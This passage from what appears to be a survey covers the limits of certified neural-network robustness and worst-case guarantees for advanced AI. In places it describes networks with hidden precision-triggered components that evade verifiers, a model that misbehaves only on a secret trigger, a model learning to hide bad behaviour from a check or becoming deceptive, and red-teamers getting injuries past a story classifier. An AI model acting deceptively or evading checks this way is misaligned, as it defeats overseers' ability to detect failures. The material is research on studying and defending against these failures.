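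### Natural corruptions and camera movement

Fog, blur and lighting changes usually move an image well outside a small $\ell_\infty$ ball, so any robustness to them is a side effect of training. Mao and colleagues tested their CTBENCH networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, and divided each network's accuracy on corrupted digits by its accuracy on clean ones. Certified training did better than ordinary training on most corruptions, and better than adversarial training on one that reduces digits to their edges. Both certified and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on brightness changes. The networks' ranking by certified accuracy did not predict their ranking on corrupted images.

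A defender can turn a physical change into a perturbation set and verify the network on that set. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, does this for a camera moving in a room. It computes the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks the network on the box of images within those ranges. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the three best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, proving 93 robust and finding errors in 6. The box also contains images that no camera position would produce, so those six errors might never occur in practice.

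However, the images are only 32 by 56 pixels, and the certified camera movements are typically a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move outside that range almost immediately.

### When the correct label changes

Enlarging the perturbation set creates a different problem, because the original label may be wrong for some of the added images. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so a network certified to keep classifying the image as a 6 under that rotation is guaranteed to misclassify it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "invariance adversarial examples" for perturbed inputs whose true class has changed while the network's prediction has stayed the same.

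They looked for these cases on MNIST inside the standard $\ell_\infty$ balls. At a radius of 0.4, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while the black around it rises to 0.4, which leaves little contrast. Their automated method took a digit, found a similar-looking one from another class and moved the first towards the second as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the modified digits, mixed with unmodified ones, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

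| Radius | Automated changes that gave the digit a new label | Hand-made changes that did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP on the images altered within a radius of 0.4, where its certified accuracy was 87%. On the automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the true label stays the same within that radius.

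An allowed perturbation can change an image's correct label even when there is a gap between the classes in the dataset. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. At a radius of 0.4, the perturbation sets of that pair overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both. At 0.3, no two training images with different labels have overlapping sets, but people saw a different digit in at least a fifth of the altered images. Those images lie in parts of the space where MNIST has no examples.

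Training for robustness makes these errors more common. On the automatically generated examples at radius 0.4 that changed the label people gave, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% accuracy under conventional attacks at that radius, agreed only 8% of the time. Among the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with PGD, those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often.

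Certifying a smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't entirely solve it. On CIFAR-10, the standard radius of 8/255 is well below the 25/255 at which perturbations can reliably fool people, according to work that Tramèr and colleagues cite. Even at 8/255, though, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as noisy ones brought the MNIST networks closer to human judgement, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

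A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### A certificate for the wrong class

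For an unlabelled image, a certificate shows that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation it covers, but not that the prediction is correct. An adversary who can make larger changes can move an image so far into the region of a wrong class that the wrong prediction also stays the same under perturbations of the certified size.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that changes to an image can be large in every common norm yet hard to see. They used smooth shifts of light and shade, which leave the picture looking natural. For every test image on which a classifier using randomised smoothing gave an answer, their less restricted attack produced an altered image that the classifier labelled wrongly but still certified. They also made such images for networks trained with CROWN-IBP.

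A large certified radius is therefore no sign that the label is right. On CIFAR-10 with noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones. Attacked images also had the larger average radius at the other three noise levels. On ImageNet, their radius was slightly larger at the lowest noise level but clearly smaller at the two higher levels (0.38 compared with 0.61 at $\sigma = 0.5$). Setting a minimum radius might filter out some attacks there, but it would also reject many natural images.

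Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) notes that adversarial examples can carry certificates, and presents an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. The attack found the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

Rejecting every input that has no certificate catches all successful attacks within the certified radius, but not images from outside the radius that have certificates of their own. Catching those would require a separate test of whether the image resembles the training data, and an adversary could attack that test too.

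### Rounding in the deployed network

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the networks' calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, only even whole numbers are available just above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. Suppose a neuron has to add $1$, $1$, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. In that order, the computer gets the correct answer, 2. If it starts with $2^{24}$ and then adds the 1s one at a time, each sum rounds back to $2^{24}$, and adding $-2^{24}$ gives 0.

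Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such discrepancies to find counterexamples to a complete verifier's proofs. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took 32 images from each dataset that the verifier had declared robust. They darkened each image until the verifier only just proved it robust, then searched the perturbation set for an image that the network misclassified. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running network misclassified an image that the verifier had proved it would classify correctly. The rate was highest for a fast method with larger rounding errors, which failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

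The search succeeded only on images that started with a margin of at most 0.00032, so rounding is unlikely to overcome a comfortable margin in an honestly trained network. Looser bounds also leave some room for error. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions, so it made no false claim about them.

That protection disappears if the adversary supplies the network. Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was false on every implementation they tried. They reject demanding a larger margin or radius as a fix, because an adversary can design a network that magnifies rounding errors.

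### What outward rounding repairs

Careful implementations of interval arithmetic round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the resulting interval always contains the exact mathematical answer. The interval also contains the deployed network's answer if the verifier uses the same precision and adds numbers in the same order as the deployed computer.

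The guarantee can fail if the computer adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. In the example with $2^{24}$, a verifier that adds the two ones first never rounds, so its interval is exactly $[2, 2]$. A computer that starts with $2^{24}$ returns 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had started with $2^{24}$, outward rounding would have given $[0, 4]$, which covers both answers. No simple rule, such as starting with the largest number, always finds an order that covers every possible result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

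One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on MNIST networks with a hidden component that reacts to the precision or order of the arithmetic. Each network had an accuracy of 98.11% with the component off and 0.11% with it on. In one network, changing the number of images that a graphics chip processed at once was enough to flip the behaviour. All ten configurations caught the easiest version of the component but missed the version that reacts to precision and the hardest of the versions that react to order. However, none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that hardest version.

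This is a serious problem for someone who downloads a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to accept or reject it, but less so for a developer verifying their own network.

Two repairs look workable, but both restrict how the network runs. The developer can fix the precision and order of every operation and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded IBP is then sound, but they don't offer a verifier that follows the operations this way. Alternatively, the developer can restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid. If both are multiples of 1/64, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/4,096, so rounding to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than 1/8,192. Jia and Rinard point out that verification is already sound and complete for binarised networks, an extreme version of this idea. They add that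 researchers know much less about training quantised networks to be robust.

### Bugs in verifiers

A programming error can also produce a false proof. If one tool reports a proof of a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, but the organisers later found that these results were unsound.

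In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built cases with known answers to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of a perturbation set and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps could find. A verifier that claims to prove robustness in one of these cases must have a bug.

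Three well-known verifiers failed: $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two gave false proofs for networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its average. Both relied on the same software library, which wrongly treated the distance between windows as always equal to their width. Agreement between the two tools would have looked like independent confirmation, even though they shared the bug. The library's developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues reported it. Marabou reported proofs for 90% of the cases for one vision transformer and 100% for another, and nobody has established why.

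The networks in this benchmark have at most 75 input values, so it can expose bugs but can't show that a verifier is free of them.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. In the 2026 main track, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 such failures, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases and had one failure, on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 cases and no failures. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of the code.

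These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. They may also omit some false proofs, because the organisers normally reject a proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Competition organisers also have to deal with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the perturbation set and ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

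Developers are under pressure to make verifiers more powerful, which usually makes them more complicated. Konstantin Kaulen ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, and 2,994 of the 60,000 cases remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% of images undecided, while a wider network had 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. The wider network could therefore be more robust, and its lower score may partly reflect the verifier's limits.

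### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could write its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. A bug in the verifier would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate. Some verifiers already do this, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with the verifier it was built for. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal.

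IBP is easier to check because the whole proof is a short calculation that anyone can repeat with an independent program. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks, such a program would confirm nearly all the certificates at 8/255 but none at 2/255, where every certificate came from a more complicated verifier.

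## Whether such guarantees reach large models and unspecified failures

Most of the certificates described so far cover small image classifiers and one formally defined failure, a wrong label inside a stated perturbation set. People who worry about advanced AI are usually concerned with larger models and failures that are harder to define, such as an assistant deceiving its users or an agent permanently destroying data.

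The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful AI systems, because they could quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, they must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with a small probability. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, and less with ordinary mistakes.

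A calculation by Evan Hubinger, who developed some of Christiano's ideas in 2019, shows how little a clean test record guarantees. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably $n$ times and will run another $m$ times on inputs from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and 99.9% over the next billion. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate would get smaller numbers, but the calculation also assumes that deployment looks exactly like testing, which is optimistic.

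### Christiano's three routes

Christiano saw three ways to improve worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, verification and transparency.

Adversarial training misses failures that the adversary doesn't find, as the Go programs showed. Christiano gives the example of a system whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. If the system encounters a million times as many situations in deployment as it did in testing, about 20 failures will appear that the developers never saw.

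Verification would cover those too, but it must handle the complexity of large models and needs a precise definition of failure.

Transparency means looking inside the model to see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano is hopeful about it because gradient descent only makes a part of the network capable if that part does something during training. A malign failure needs capable parts, so researchers might find those parts active on ordinary training data. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that transparency adds safety but doesn't guarantee it, since nobody can show that the tools reveal every way a model might fail.

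### A specification nobody can write

Shah objected mainly to verification, since every certificate needs a specification. An image classifier's specification can be written in one line, requiring the margin to stay positive throughout the box, but nobody can write a similar line for "does nothing catastrophic". He added that verification involves checking the specification far more often than training does, which is a problem if each check requires careful human judgement. Christiano answered that verification might add little overhead when the safety property is easy to satisfy and the hard part is producing useful behaviour.

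Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind was more optimistic in a 2019 interview. He compared the problem to software engineering, where programs often fail to do what their programmers intended, and engineers use testing and formal verification on critical systems such as traffic lights. He agreed that finding the right specification is a major challenge, but treated it as a research problem and said people can learn and refine specifications. Shah thought the comparison failed because engineers probably can write formal safety rules for a traffic light.

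The handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered give some support to both sides. The specification "keep the label within a radius of 0.4" was wrong, and researchers found this out by showing people the altered digits. But correcting a specification this way requires people who can recognise a bad outcome, and a chance to fix the specification before that outcome does harm.

The same disagreement appears in the debate about guaranteed safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. The programme has three components: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that issues a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

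Andrew Dickson objected later that year that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. For threats that involve biology or human behaviour, he argued, nobody has accurate enough models or detailed enough data to support a strong guarantee. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale when a robustness guarantee depends on the chosen perturbation set. The objection is stronger for the general-purpose agents that make people want guarantees than for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers already model well.

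### Looking for a description of the failure

Some failures are easy to trigger but almost impossible to find in advance. Christiano gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he proposed the example. No adversary could produce that input during training, but the model would recognise it immediately if someone published the factors.

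Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger formalised, lets the adversary describe a kind of input instead of producing one. If $\alpha$ is such a description, he approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour as

$$\max_\alpha\; P(\alpha \text{ is true of the input}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha \text{ is true}).$$

If the factors appear in one input in a million and always trigger the failure, the product of the two probabilities is one in a million. An overseer that can examine the model's internals estimates both probabilities, and training then lowers their product. The method therefore depends on progress in transparency. Hubinger hoped to use it to enforce some easily checked internal condition that rules out deception.

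Interval bound propagation (IBP) relaxes the adversary's task by letting it choose hidden values that no input produces. Christiano suggested extending this idea to failures without a written definition. Developers would take a learned judge that recognises catastrophes, teach it to assess impossible internal states as well, and train an adversary against it. The result would be statistical evidence rather than a proof, because the judge could be wrong.

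A critic of Hubinger's version worried that training against the check would teach a model to pass it while hiding the bad behaviour. Hubinger acknowledged the risk but expected it to be an ordinary overfitting problem, provided the check takes effect before the model becomes deceptive.

### A filter for descriptions of injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the first of Christiano's routes on a failure they deliberately did not define formally. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Human contractors judged what counted as an injury, and no formula defined it, so the team could not use certificates.

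They trained a baseline classifier on labelled excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results. Contractors first wrote adversarial examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier. They set a very strict rejection threshold, so the filter discarded about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the quality of the remaining text did not measurably decline.

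| Measure | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injurious continuations after filtering (2.4% without a filter) | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Injuries missed in the random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last three rows come from the final version of the paper, in which Ziegler and colleagues gave more weight to how long an attack takes. Two misses are too few to show whether adversarial training changed the failure rate on random text, because they are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3% of injuries. The filter performed very well on average but poorly in the worst case, since a person with the right tool needed less than half an hour to get an injury past it.

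The team later said its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated flagrant failures. One researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Most of those attacks were borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. The team did not consider the project a fair test of what adversarial training could achieve, because better choices might have given better results.

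### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The injury filter's failure rate was near the limit of what 100,000 labelled examples can measure. Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate much smaller probabilities without waiting for the failures to occur.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. It defines the problem for small transformers as estimating how often a random input makes the model choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) when this is too rare to observe by sampling. It compares two approaches.

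Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by favoring inputs that cause it, then correcting for the change in sampling. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and a modified sampler produces it one time in ten. If each failure is $10^8$ times more likely under the modified sampler than under the original distribution, the estimate is $0.1 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-9}$.

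The other approach extrapolates from the network's internal activations. One version splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. Importance sampling did better overall, which disappointed ARC, whose ideas had inspired the extrapolation approach.

Both methods can be badly wrong about the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, while recombination tends to overestimate. Their alternative reaches the event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method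 beat recombination on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred toward overestimating, which may be preferable when the failure would be catastrophic.

Other work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random sampling from a model produces a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change a model's weights to make the failure common, then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. They tested more than 300 events, some with a probability of $10^{-9}$, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the events rarer than $10^{-7}$ that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training.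 On GPT-2, 95% of its estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

That precision is enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the method needs a test for whether each output is a failure and a smooth score to guide the search towards failures, so the specification problem remains. If the modified model misses a common way of failing, the estimate will usually be too low, much as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

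*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely rare failures are without training a second model. The method uses the model's internal representations to judge which partly written outputs are likely to end in the failure, and repeatedly shifts its samples towards them. It improved on plain sampling in safety tasks with both small and modern large models. Extrapolating a bell curve from ordinary outputs is unreliable, since *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the distributions it measured were far from normal, with rare outcomes more likely than such a curve predicts.

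ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the weights without running the model. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, push an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, much as IBP pushes a box. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to measure with a similar amount of computation.

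So far this method works only for networks with random weights. Training creates patterns in the activations that the approximation doesn't track, and ARC expects them to be much harder to handle. The method also gives an estimate of an average, not a proof.

ARC ultimately hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still thinks it is worth trying because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before then.

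### Why boxes fit text badly

A small change to an image changes its pixel values slightly, so a box is a natural perturbation set. Text consists of separate tokens, with no intermediate values between "good" and "great". But a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, so a verifier can use the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. If two synonyms had the embeddings $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the box would also contain $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which may not correspond to any word.

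A 512-word review with eight synonyms for every word has $9^{512}$ versions, a 489-digit number. IBP covers them all in one pass by propagating a box that contains them.

Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens, makes the bounds looser. It takes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and each weight may lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The average is always 10. But basic interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent, so it allows anything from $2 + 2 = 4$ to $8 + 8 = 16$, and the next layer's bounds are computed from this wider range.

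Researchers have certified text classifiers against word substitutions and built verifiers for transformers. But Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that these methods handle inputs of a given length, and that verifiers that unroll a sequence need more computation for longer sequences. An attacker can also add pages of new text to a chatbot's input, which a certificate against word substitutions doesn't cover.

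### Intervals over a context of any length

Xie and Alanwar study models that read text one token at a time and summarise it in a state of fixed size. For these models, IBP takes the same amount of computation per token regardless of text length. Whether its bounds remain useful depends on how the model updates its state.

In Mamba and some similar models, each number in the state follows the rule

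$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1,$$

where $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains and $u_t$ is the new information. If $a_t$ is always 0.5 and each $u_t$ is uncertain by 0.1, the uncertainty in $h_t$ grows towards 0.2 and never passes it. Boxes are exact here, given the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$. Computing those intervals still loses a great deal. In ordinarily trained models, for tiny changes to the embeddings, IBP overstated the loss of margin by a factor of between about 500 and 178,000, but this factor barely changed as the context grew.

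Other models rotate their state, which causes the wrapping effect. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step turns a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. If the inputs vary by at most $\epsilon$, the state stays within $4.7\epsilon$ of zero, but the box around it grows by about 20% per step and has a radius of about 200 million times $\epsilon$ after 100 steps. Disks avoid this problem because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape. On two trained models of this type, boxes certified no documents for an infinitely long context, while disks certified 89% and 93.5% of documents against very small changes to the embeddings.

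The third case is LSTMs and GRUs, older designs in which the state helps control its own update. Their IBP boxes can expand even when the system contracts. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM in which small input changes have only small effects, but the IBP interval grows to a width of at least 0.94, however small the changes. IBP again does not account for the cancellation that keeps the real state stable. In trained LSTMs and GRUs, IBP could not certify any document against a change to a single token 128 or more positions before the end.

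For models of the first type, Xie and Alanwar derive a certificate that covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a fixed passage, even if the adversary alters every copy differently. Ordinary IBP training may not produce models that can be certified this way, because it uses only inputs of limited length. In Mamba, a state value that decays very slowly also takes in new information very slowly. With $a_t = 0.99999$, an uncertainty that would eventually reach 1 is only 0.005 after 512 tokens, so it barely affects the training loss.

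Including the unlimited context in the training loss helped. Small models of one type, trained this way and with a limit on how slowly they could forget, classified 83.7% of film reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, they had a certificate against synonym substitutions that held for any number of copies of the passage. But these models had only two layers of width 64, and after 4,096 neutral tokens they retained no detectable trace of the review.

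The certificates also covered very little of what an attacker could write. 75.7% of reviews had a certificate when the added context was a single neutral token repeated any number of times, but no reviews had one when the context could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight tokens.
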